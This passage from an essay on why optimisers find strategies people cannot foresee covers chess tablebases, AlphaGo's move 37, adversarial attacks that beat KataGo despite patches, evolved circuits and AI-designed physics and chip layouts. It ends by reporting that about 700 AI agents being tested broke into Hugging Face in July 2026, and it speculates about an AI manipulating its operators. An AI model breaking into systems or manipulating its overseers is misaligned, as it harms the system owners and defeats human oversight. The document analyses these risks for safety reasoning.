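Checklists record what people learned from seeing a system fail. The fault-tree experiment suggests that a full checklist draws attention to hazards people would otherwise underrate, but an incomplete one makes them underestimate what it omits. A designer who writes her own list before reading the checklist might still benefit from it and be less prone to underestimating what it leaves out.

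Another technique, often called a premortem, is to suppose that a plan has already failed and then explain why. This makes it easier for people to criticise a plan that their colleagues like. It may do less to bring unfamiliar failures to mind, because people in the fault-tree task also started from a failure and still neglected the missing branches. The mechanics were also explaining a failure that had already happened, and their explanations were very incomplete.

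A firm can also hire people to attack its plans. They have no reason to protect the plan, and nobody will think they favour the ugly options they propose, because proposing them is their job. The Oklahoma results suggest that whom the firm hires matters more than how much it pays. Money did not improve the students' lists, and divergent thinking made far more difference than anything else the laboratory had studied. Even a good adversary may be ignored. Arbital describes an "apple pie problem", in which people are so attached to a noble objective that they cannot accept a counterexample even after someone points it out.

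A designer in 2026 can also ask a language model for options. A model trained on a large part of what people have written may suggest ambulance lanes even if nobody at the parcel firm knows about them, and it can produce thousands of suggestions with little effort. But because of that training, its suggestions may also lean towards what people commonly think of. Asking several models trained on similar text may add less variety than asking several people with different jobs. The Oklahoma method would be a reasonable way to test how much a model adds. The designer would pool the model's list with the lists of a dozen people and count the useful actions that only the model proposed.

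Someone also has to read a long list. Each Oklahoma student sorted 180 cards to find the best 60 actions, but nobody could do the same with 180,000. A person or another model would have to choose which suggestions people see, and keeping only the most plausible ones would tend to discard the strange options that the exercise was meant to find.

### Hazard lists in aviation and spaceflight

Industries such as aviation have built good hazard lists, and flying is very safe. The experiments may understate what such industries can do, because they tested individuals working for an hour or two, while an aircraft manufacturer has specialists, procedures and decades of records. But those records include accidents, after which investigators worked out why the aircraft crashed and engineers added the cause to the list if it was not already there.

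Accidents can also affect whether an organisation uses the methods it already has, as happened at NASA. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), methods of risk assessment came out of American aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s, and fault trees were popular by the middle of the decade. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. This discouraged NASA from calculating risks, and it relied instead on qualitative methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a system's parts and ask how each might fail and what would happen if it did. NASA recognised the importance of fault trees and of calculating probabilities only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

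This history is about NASA's methods, so it does not show how many of the hazards on its lists came from accidents. To measure that, one could take a hazard list written before a new type of aircraft first flew and count how many of the aircraft's later accidents had causes on the list.

A list can also be good enough for aviation but not for an optimiser. If a list covers 99% of the failures that occur, only one failure in a hundred will be a surprise. But an optimiser picks the highest-scoring option, so if that option is in the missing 1%, the optimiser will choose it every time.

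Still, aviation has one technique that relies much less on imagination. Engineers doing a failure analysis can work through a list of parts, so they do not have to recall every hazard. The parcel firm could likewise check whether vans may use each of the few thousand roads on its city map, although it cannot review all 2.4 quintillion routes. This check would reveal the ambulance lane even though nobody had thought of it, because every route consists of roads on the map. Nobody has a comparable list for an AI that can write software and send messages to strangers.

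## Board games

A board game has a complete list of possible actions, unlike an AI that can write software. The rules determine which moves are legal, nothing off the board affects the result, and a player usually wants only to win, so U and V are nearly the same. If people still cannot predict a strong player's move or judge whether it is good, the cause can't be an unknown rule.

### Tic-tac-toe

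Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 possible positions, or 765 if rotations and mirror images count as one. A patient person could write down the best reply to each, so even a flawless program can only draw against someone who knows the game.

Even in tic-tac-toe, people can't always predict the next move. All nine opening moves lead to a draw against correct replies, so a flawless machine might choose any of them. Its opponent is safe without predicting its choice, because she has a reply ready for every option.

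### Chess endgame tables

Chess as a whole is far too big for such preparation, but computers have done it for positions with few pieces left. An endgame table, or tablebase, covers every position with a given set of pieces and records who wins if both sides play perfectly. The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed the idea in 1965. Since 2018, complete tables have covered all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. There are about 424 trillion positions with exactly seven, and the most compact table for them takes up 18.4 terabytes.

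King and queen against a lone king is a simple case. Because the board is symmetrical, the program needs to consider only ten squares for the lone king. That leaves at most 60 squares for the other king and 62 for the queen, or 37,200 arrangements, each with either side to move. If White has the queen, the program works backwards from the end of the game:

1. It marks every position in which Black is in checkmate.
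2. It marks every position in which White can move to a checkmate.
3. It marks every position in which Black can move, but only to positions from step 2.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, going one move further from mate each time, until it finds nothing new to mark. The remaining positions are draws.

If a move captures a piece, the program looks up the result in the table for the smaller set of pieces, so the builders have to start with the smallest tables. Another program then checks that every entry agrees with the entries for the positions one move later.

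The tables have corrected some old opinions. In 1851, Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling argued that a king and knight could hold off a king and two bishops by setting up a fortress. The tables show that the bishops generally win within 78 moves. The composer Erik Pogosyants published a chess problem whose intended solution ended with castling, but a table shows that a simple pawn move also wins.

In chess endgames with seven pieces or fewer, the longest forced win takes 549 moves. Nobody has finished the endgame tables for eight pieces, but in 2021 Marc Bourzutschky found an eight-piece position in which the winner needs 584 moves just to reach a decisive capture, a promotion or mate.

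People can play through these games without learning much from them. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands some wins of more than 200 moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. The trainer Mark Dvoretsky thought that wonders based on complex computer analysis instead of sharp ideas would probably interest only certain aesthetes. Neither man was a grandmaster. John Nunn, who is a grandmaster, had more success with ordinary endings and wrote three books based on detailed study of the tables.

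A grandmaster who saw the first of those 549 moves could not tell from the position that it wins, although she knows every rule of chess. This comes close to strong cognitive uncontainability, and the only facts she lacks follow from those rules. She still has excellent reason to trust the move without understanding it, because of how the program built the table and the consistency check.

An exhaustive search finds the true maximum of U but cannot correct a mistake in U, so a table can still solve a slightly different problem from the player's. Tables leave out castling, so Pogosyants's own solution does not appear in them. Some also ignore the fifty-move rule, which lets either player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a listed win may be only a draw in a tournament. A table that minimises the moves to the next decisive capture or mate can rank taking a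 rook and mating on the third move above a mate in two.

### Predicting Deep Blue

No table covers a full game of chess, so players rely on judgment and search. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million moves a second. An early version lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4 to 2 in 1996, and an improved one beat him by 3½ to 2½ the following year. Arbital's *Deep Blue* credits the machine with the first superhuman chess, relative to the best human player of the time.

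Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making those moves, so nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict them all. According to Arbital, programmers who write a superhuman chess program therefore give up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

The argument rules out predicting every move, but most moves may still be predictable. Many chess moves are obvious, such as taking back a queen after an exchange. A club player might foresee thirty of Deep Blue's forty moves in a game and still lose because of the other ten. The moves she fails to foresee will tend to include the ones that decide the game, so predicting most of the moves would do little to help her.

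She can still predict that she will lose, because she knows what her opponent is trying to do and that it is able to do it. The passenger in *Belief in Intelligence* can predict that he will reach the airport for the same reason. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* compares such an opponent with one that picks at random among moves that look reasonable to her. She can't predict this opponent's next move either, but she has no reason to expect its moves to turn out surprisingly well. She is equally unsure of both opponents' next moves, but her confidence about the result differs because she knows different things about how they choose.

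The club player's forecast depends on both her opponent's objective and its skill. If somebody reprogrammed Deep Blue to lose as quickly as possible, its moves would be no easier to predict, but she would expect it to lose. If she knew that her opponent was programmed to win but not how well it played, she could not forecast the result.

People can learn about a program's skill without being able to match it. According to Arbital, Deep Blue's programmers could reach a well-justified but abstract belief about its play by reasoning about how it searched. Deep Blue's 1996 defeat shows that such reasoning can't establish exactly how strong a program is. Game results are a better measure, and chess programs have now played enough games against people to leave little doubt about their strength. But a record of wins is evidence about play against similar opponents, and an unusual opponent may do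 much better.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that several creative moves in the second game, on 10 March, surprised the expert commentators.

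AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37. DeepMind estimated that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it, according to History of Information. AlphaGo could be used to make such estimates because, as Google DeepMind explains, it learned from thousands of expert games before improving by playing against versions of itself. A professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture said that move 37 went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced human would have played it.

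Move 37 surprised Go players because they misjudged an option they could see, whereas the Oklahoma students left out actions they had not thought of. After 36 moves, about 325 points were still empty, and anyone could have listed them all. Nearly every expert would have crossed move 37 off that list. A complete list therefore helps only people who can tell which entries matter. The parcel firm could check every road on its map and still approve the ambulance lane if the person checking thought it was an ordinary street.

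In the fourth game of the same match, however, Lee won with a move that DeepMind also rated at 1 in 10,000. So people can still find an option that they hardly ever choose.

Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that merely calculated probabilities, but Move 37 convinced him it was creative. Experts did not foresee the move, so it was uncontainable in the ordinary sense. It was not uncontainable in the strong sense, because they came to see its merit, although they had the advantage of watching the rest of the game and knowing who won.

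### The attack on KataGo

KataGo, a free Go program released in 2019, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built an opponent that loses to amateurs but beat KataGo in nearly every game, the opposite of what anyone would have expected from KataGo's skill.

An adversarial Go program learned by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's neural network for its output in any position, but had no access to the network's weights. Because the program learned only from its own side of these games, it had to find KataGo's weaknesses but did not have to become good at Go in general.

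The attacker first found a trick with passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker secured one corner and scattered hopeless stones through KataGo's much larger territory. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the computer scoring rules gave KataGo no credit for areas that still contained enemy stones. This trick won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It looks like a technicality, since human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

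Researchers repeated the training against the corrected version of KataGo and got a better attack. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them, and the attacker captures the whole ring at once. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers the estimate only one move before the capture.

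Researchers measure KataGo's look-ahead in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Against the corrected program, the ring attack won all 1,048 games when KataGo used no look-ahead and 95.7% of 1,052 games when it used 4,096 visits, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. Against the uncorrected program at 4,096 visits, the attack won 97.3%. More look-ahead reduced KataGo's losses, but very slowly. It still lost 82% of games with a million visits and 72% with ten million, though these two figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, one move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

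The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats any human, but amateurs easily beat the attacker. KataGo's skill against normal opponents had predicted its results well only because nobody had searched for an abnormal opponent.

The attack is also simple enough for people to copy. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a very large advantage. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs.

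Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. So a program found a strategy that a large group of stronger players had missed, though any of them could have understood it. This is good evidence that a search can surprise people without being cleverer than them.

KataGo evaluates the positions that arise in normal play very accurately. The attacker searched for positions that it evaluates wrongly, and found them using a small fraction of the compute used to train KataGo. This matters for inspection because an evaluator's record on ordinary cases may be a poor guide to how it will do on cases that an optimiser has selected to fool it. In this case, human players could have corrected KataGo's evaluation, because they see the danger to the ring of stones at a glance.

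### Attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-written positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the new version had beaten the original attacker in all 50 games while using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the newer versions, using about half as much computing as its original training. The retrained attacker won 47% of games against the May version at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different ring.

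In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried two further defences. Each did well against attacks it had already encountered but often lost to an attacker trained specifically against it.

| Defence | Result against earlier attacks | Games lost to newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | Won all 1,000 games | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Training on hand-written ring positions | Stopped losing to the original ring attack | 47% (May 2023 version) and 65% (December 2023) at 4,096 visits; 56% (May 2024) at 65,536 visits |
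| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Usually won, given at least 16 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| A different kind of neural network | Lost 2.5% to the original ring attack at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Training on hand-written positions also did not prevent a different kind of attack. Tseng and colleagues found that the December 2023 version of KataGo would needlessly give away two stones, as if it could take one back. The rule against repeating a position made the recapture illegal, and the attacker used the delay to revive a dead group. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead.

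Tseng and colleagues used the nine rounds of attack and defence to try to exhaust the supply of attacks. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version could beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, with about a quarter as much training computing as its opponent. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original attack had worked well at 4,096 visits, so the defence had made some progress.

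Most strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that these networks learn a local test of whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. To check this theory, Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Their program reached roughly the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals, but it was still vulnerable to rings. The researchers suspect the training method, because a program that learns by playing copies of itself may rarely encounter the strange positions it misjudges.

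The ring attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, but they are similar enough that a human defends against all of them in much the same way. KataGo did not generalise from one to the next. Each patch made the attack it targeted less effective but left a similar attack that worked almost as well as the original had, which is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training would remove, or a huge number of errors that new attackers could always exploit. The results so far suggest one broad weakness that patches have only partly fixed, along with at least one unrelated flaw.

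Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility of a better defence. Every defence they tested increased the computing needed for an attack, and defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so a faster way of finding attacks would let KataGo practise against many more. The developer could also keep updating KataGo during an attack, so that the attacker has no fixed copy to study. As of October 2026, no later defence seems to have passed a test of this kind.

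### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players learned the ring attack by studying a program's games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to make this sort of learning systematic in chess. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself, without imitating human games. They wanted to extract any ideas it had that no human player had thought of, and teach them to some of the world's best players.

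"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" treats a concept as a direction in the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes when it processes a position. The researchers searched for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from the ones it rejected. They kept only concepts that were new, judged by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones, and teachable, judged by whether another version of the program could learn them from examples.

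Four grandmasters first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people lack, but that people can grasp this knowledge.

Four grandmasters are a small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. AlphaZero's choice served as the correct answer, so the scores measure whether the grandmasters came to agree with the program. A player can learn to agree by picking up a habit without being able to say why it works. Still, the grandmasters improved on positions they had not seen, which memorising the earlier answers would not explain.

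The filter for teachability limits the result further. Schut and colleagues discarded any concept that another program could not learn from examples, so their experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a reason to expect that many such concepts are harder to translate into human terms. They examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. This does not prove that the deeper layers contain anything unteachable, since they may contain ideas that people have not yet named, which are what Schut and colleagues were looking for.

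Teaching probably works best where one idea applies to many positions, as it did for the grandmasters. The 549-move win may contain no such idea. If its moves have nothing in common except that each is the best available, a teacher has little to pass on, and a player who wants to win that ending will have to look up every move.

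## Evolved circuits and machine-made designs

The rules of a board game determine what every move does. A configurable computer chip can have an equally complete list of settings, but the effect of a setting can't be predicted from the manual alone, because it also depends on the chip's physics. In an experiment at the University of Sussex, presented in 1996, a computer search found a setting that did something no one would expect from the manual.

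### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used simulated evolution to configure a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells that software can rewire. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the cells, controlled by 1,800 bits, which allow 2¹⁸⁰⁰ (about 10⁵⁴²) settings. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

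Engineers would normally time the waves with a clock, or filter them with resistors and capacitors, but Thompson provided neither. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 0.1 milliseconds, at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought a hundred such cells could not do the task.

The search worked as follows:

1. A desktop computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
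2. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. A string scored higher the more its average output voltage differed between the two tones.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 by combining and copying strings, with a preference for high scorers, and flipping two or three bits in each.
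4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 generations.

This came to about 250,000 trials of five seconds each and took two to three weeks. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best of them put out a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. Around generation 4,100, the last stray spikes disappeared, and the circuit seemed perfect on an oscilloscope.

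To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values, one after another, and undid the change whenever performance suffered. Only 32 cells were necessary. Several of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit got worse when he fixed them. In one corner the effect was small, such as an occasional stray pulse. Fixing another cell, whose output was connected to nothing, degraded the circuit severely. He suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

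Logic gates are amplifiers, and digital designers follow rules that keep them fully on or fully off. The search did not follow these rules, so it could use whatever else the amplifiers did. As a result, the circuit's score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, although 100 more generations restored perfect performance. It also performed worse on a different chip of the same model.

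The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. During the search the chip had stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and the circuit worked throughout that range. At 43°C, with a 60-watt light bulb beside the chip, the output for the high tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts. At 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the low tone was unsteady. Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect more, since the search had never scored circuits at other temperatures. He planned to repeat the search on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit would have to work on all of them to score well.

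### What people worked out about it

Engineers who later studied the circuit found that it responds to the length of each high pulse in the input, which is about 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. The output takes its correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. But all the feedback loops that the timing could depend on settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds of the pulse's start. Nothing seems to happen for the rest of the pulse, but something on the chip must differ between a long pulse and a short one.

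The engineers looked for hidden activity by monitoring power consumption, routing internal signals to the outside, and using two spare cells to build a detector for very short pulses. They found none. The circuit did not work in a computer simulation or when they rebuilt it from separate small chips.

The engineers did explain much of the rest. A pulse's length slightly changes how one part of the circuit starts to oscillate afterwards, and the other parts turn that difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the path of signals whose timing is critical, so changing those cells probably changes the delays. The engineers ruled out several explanations for the timing itself, including self-heating, and guessed that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they could not confirm this.

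Even so, their incomplete explanation supported a useful prediction about the circuit's long-term behaviour. Some circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, which a short test would not reveal. This circuit returns to the same logic state on every high pulse, so a slow build-up towards failure is very unlikely.

Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes another case, in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to look for an oscillator, a timing circuit that produces a regular wave. The search ended with transistors that worked as a radio. Later analysis often failed to explain even the designs that kept to the rules.

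### The air conditioner's blueprint

People in the tenth century could understand the problem of a hot house and suggest solutions, such as building somewhere cooler or running a stream through the living room. They could not suggest an air conditioner, which relies on the relation between a gas's pressure and temperature, and on electricity to drive a compressor. Even if they saw the exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything.

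This is strong cognitive uncontainability, in which people can see a strategy without recognising that it would work. The term describes what people know at a particular time, whether or not they could learn more. The blueprint may make sense to the medieval observer once somebody has explained pressure and electricity. Arbital separately raises the possibility of strategies that could never be explained to people, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. The medieval example doesn't show that such strategies exist.

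Thompson's circuit fits the definition well. An engineer who read the 1,800 bits in advance would have predicted failure, because the logic diagram contains nothing that could time a pulse of 500 microseconds. Simulation, the usual way of checking, would have given the same wrong answer. The engineer would have been unaware of some small property of one kind of chip, whereas the medieval observer was unaware of a law of nature.

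The search had no such knowledge either, so strong uncontainability, like the ordinary kind, doesn't require an agent that understands more than people do. The circuit was harmless because its effects were easy to bound, even though its mechanism was obscure. It could only change the voltage on one output pin, and no setting of the cells could damage the chip.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space produced by events such as black hole collisions. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected them, sends laser light along two four-kilometre arms and compares the light that comes back. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a computer to search for better layouts. Even ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, each with distances, reflectivities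 and other quantities to adjust.

The researchers searched for layouts using a template, a grid of beam splitters and mirrors with up to 463 adjustable numbers for a 5 × 5 grid. Setting a mirror to let all light through has the same effect as removing it, so changing the numbers can change the layout. The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time and found 50 designs that, in simulation, beat Voyager, a proposed successor to the current LIGO detectors. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had first tuned Voyager to each range of frequencies.

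| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity over tuned Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

Average gains are smaller. For supernovae, the best design is 1.6 times as sensitive as tuned Voyager. The volume of space that a detector covers grows with the cube of its sensitivity, so Krenn and colleagues expect 3.8 times as many observable supernovae. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* gives a 50-fold increase in observable volume, which would require a detector about 3.7 times as sensitive. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments.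 But They Work*, Rana Adhikari, who helped to optimise LIGO, says that the existing observatory would have been 10% to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known of the new ideas. That works out at a third to a half more volume.

Adhikari found the first designs incomprehensible and said he would have called them ridiculous if his students had proposed them. According to Quanta Magazine, his team needed months to understand one of them, which sent light around an extra three-kilometre ring before the light reached the detector. The design probably applied a principle for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

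Some of the difficulty came from clutter in the designs. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) notes that such a flexible template makes the system larger and that some of its elements are probably redundant. Krenn and colleagues wrote a program that removes parts with little effect on sensitivity, and it typically discards most of the lasers. They then simplified and explained three designs by hand. Most of the designs they examined share an unusual arrangement in which each arm gets its own laser, while LIGO splits a single beam between the two arms.

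Simplifying the neutron-star design halved its sensitivity, so the version people understood was worse than the one the search had found. Most of the other designs were still unexplained in 2025. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, describes many of the tricks as "completely alien" to the researchers, who had spent about two years developing and running the search.

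The researchers also found a fault in the designs without having to understand every trick. The search objective counted quantum noise and laser noise but generally left out thermal noise, which comes from the random motion of atoms in the mirror coatings. Some designs used very short cavities with 10-gram mirrors, where thermal noise was unacceptably high. Krenn and colleagues noticed this when they calculated thermal noise separately, and they reran the search with a minimum length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres. Inspection worked here because physicists already knew that thermal noise matters and how to calculate it.

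### A quantum experiment and wireless chips

Another search by Krenn's group produced a design for an experiment to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted, so that they share one quantum state. The design looked nothing like the method Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues had proposed in the early 1990s, and Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he was at first convinced it must be wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team in China led by Xiao-Song Ma reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

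Much like the medieval observer, Krenn had seen the whole design and did not believe in it, but he didn't need new physics to change his mind. The design combined known ideas from a neighbouring field, multiphoton interference, in a simpler way than Zeilinger's.

Wireless chips have proved harder to explain. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used neural networks to design the metal structures that carry radio signals on a chip. According to Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, this takes minutes, compared with weeks for conventional algorithms. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton, says of the designs in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

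*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a simpler method from the University of Southern California. Vinay Chenna's program divides up to seven layers of metal into small pixels. It starts from an ordinary shape such as a spiral, adds or removes metal at random, simulates the result and keeps the change if performance improves. The resulting designs look like QR codes. A single component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts.

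A factory has made these chips with its standard process. One power amplifier converts more than 30% of its power into signal, but Gruet gives no figure for the best conventional amplifier, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Design work that takes a team six months to a year now takes between a few days and two weeks. Neither Chenna nor his supervisor Hossein Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, can say why the shapes work so well.

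The designers can still calculate that the shapes work. The program simulated each layout from the known physics of electromagnetic fields, and another engineer could run the same simulation on the finished design. They lack an explanation short enough to remember and apply to the next chip. This case is closer to the 549-move chess win than to the air conditioner, because the designers already know the facts on which the result depends.

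A search run entirely in simulation can't use physics that the simulator leaves out. A design that seems to rely on such physics will fail when somebody builds it. Thompson's search ran on a real chip without this restriction, which is probably why his circuit is the one whose mechanism nobody could reproduce.

### Testing a design without explaining it

A test can show that a design works even if nobody knows why. The medieval observer could stand in front of a running air conditioner and feel the cold air. Thompson could watch the oscilloscope, and Ma's team could measure the particles of light. For many purposes this is enough. People used many medicines for centuries before anybody knew how they worked, though some of those medicines also slowly poisoned the people who took them.

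However, a test covers only the conditions it is run in, and an optimiser may fit its design to those conditions. The tone circuit had adapted to one region of one chip within a ten-degree temperature range. When the researchers checked sensitivity at too few frequencies, the detector search produced designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. These designs would be nearly useless at the frequencies in between. Krenn and colleagues avoided this by checking 100 frequencies in each range.

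Tests also have to measure the right thing. Running the air conditioner shows that it cools the room, but not whether its refrigerant damages the ozone layer, as some older refrigerants did. A medieval observer would not know that there was an ozone layer to measure. Engineers testing a radio chip have a fairly good list of possible harms, such as overheating and interference with other devices, and can measure each one. The less people know about a domain, the less they can rely on having such a list.

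### How common strong uncontainability might be

Arbital claims that almost all real-world domains are rich, or might be, as far as people know, because most real things interact with many other real things. The rules of chess allow only moves on the board, but a player in a real match can also bribe the opponent, drug their coffee or sabotage the cameras to make them look like a cheat.

The more cautious, precise form of the claim is that people should give at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are hardly more complicated than reporting whether a mathematical statement is provable. This claim concerns ordinary uncontainability. Anyone who hears about the cheating at chess can fully understand all of it, so the cheating does not show that strong uncontainability is common.

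The tone circuit is better evidence. Most people would consider a hundred logic cells with one input and one output a narrow domain, and the list of settings was complete, but the domain also included stray electrical effects that no manual described. If experts can misjudge part of a chip, they may well misjudge human psychology, a domain they understand much less well and one that a system can access by talking to people.

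For most problems that people could now solve with the best modern technology, a tenth-century expert could not have confirmed that the solution would work. People then had much the same brains as people now, so this historical argument does not depend on greater intelligence.

But the argument may be weaker today, because modern people have well-tested theories of heat, gases and electricity that people in the tenth century lacked. The recent designs suggest that experts still miss a great deal but can recognise it when they see it. The physicist Aephraim Steinberg pointed out to Quanta Magazine that thousands of physicists had thought about LIGO for 40 years and had missed the useful ring. Once physicists saw it, they traced it to theory already in print. These cases are not a fair sample, because researchers publicise the strange designs and nobody has counted the ordinary ones. They also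 all come from physics and engineering, which people understand unusually well.

### Physical limits

The main reply is that well-tested laws limit even strategies nobody has imagined. A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing the nucleus, so we can rule out turning one metal into the other with any mixture of non-radioactive reagents, without having to list the mixtures.

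Such limits hold only under certain conditions. The engineers who thought the tone circuit impossible also had a well-tested theory, digital logic, which works very reliably when a circuit follows the design rules. Thompson's search broke those rules, so the theory no longer applied. The limit from chemistry is more secure because it follows from the structure of atoms, whereas digital logic is a simplification that holds only when designers build circuits in a certain way. Anyone who relies on a limit therefore has to ask whether the system could break the conditions behind it.

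The Fermi paradox is weaker evidence for a limit, in this case on faster-than-light travel. Such travel would let alien civilisations reach us from much further away, and we have seen none. But civilisations may be very rare, in which case we can infer little about physics from their absence. The argument also covers only abilities whose effects would be visible across space. Astronomers would see no sign of an agent that had found a new way to manipulate its operators, so the lack of such signs is not evidence that no such method exists.

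Physical laws also rule out results more readily than methods. Chemistry prevents a machine told to obtain gold from making it out of lead in a beaker, but places no useful limit on buying the gold, stealing it or persuading somebody to hand it over.

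## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

The searches for circuits, detectors and chips produced designs, which people could test before relying on them. An AI agent that writes and runs software acts while it searches, so people may not see what it chose until after it has caused harm. In July 2026, about 700 agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

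Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had broken in. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were working for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and relied on error-prone AI agents to read most of them.

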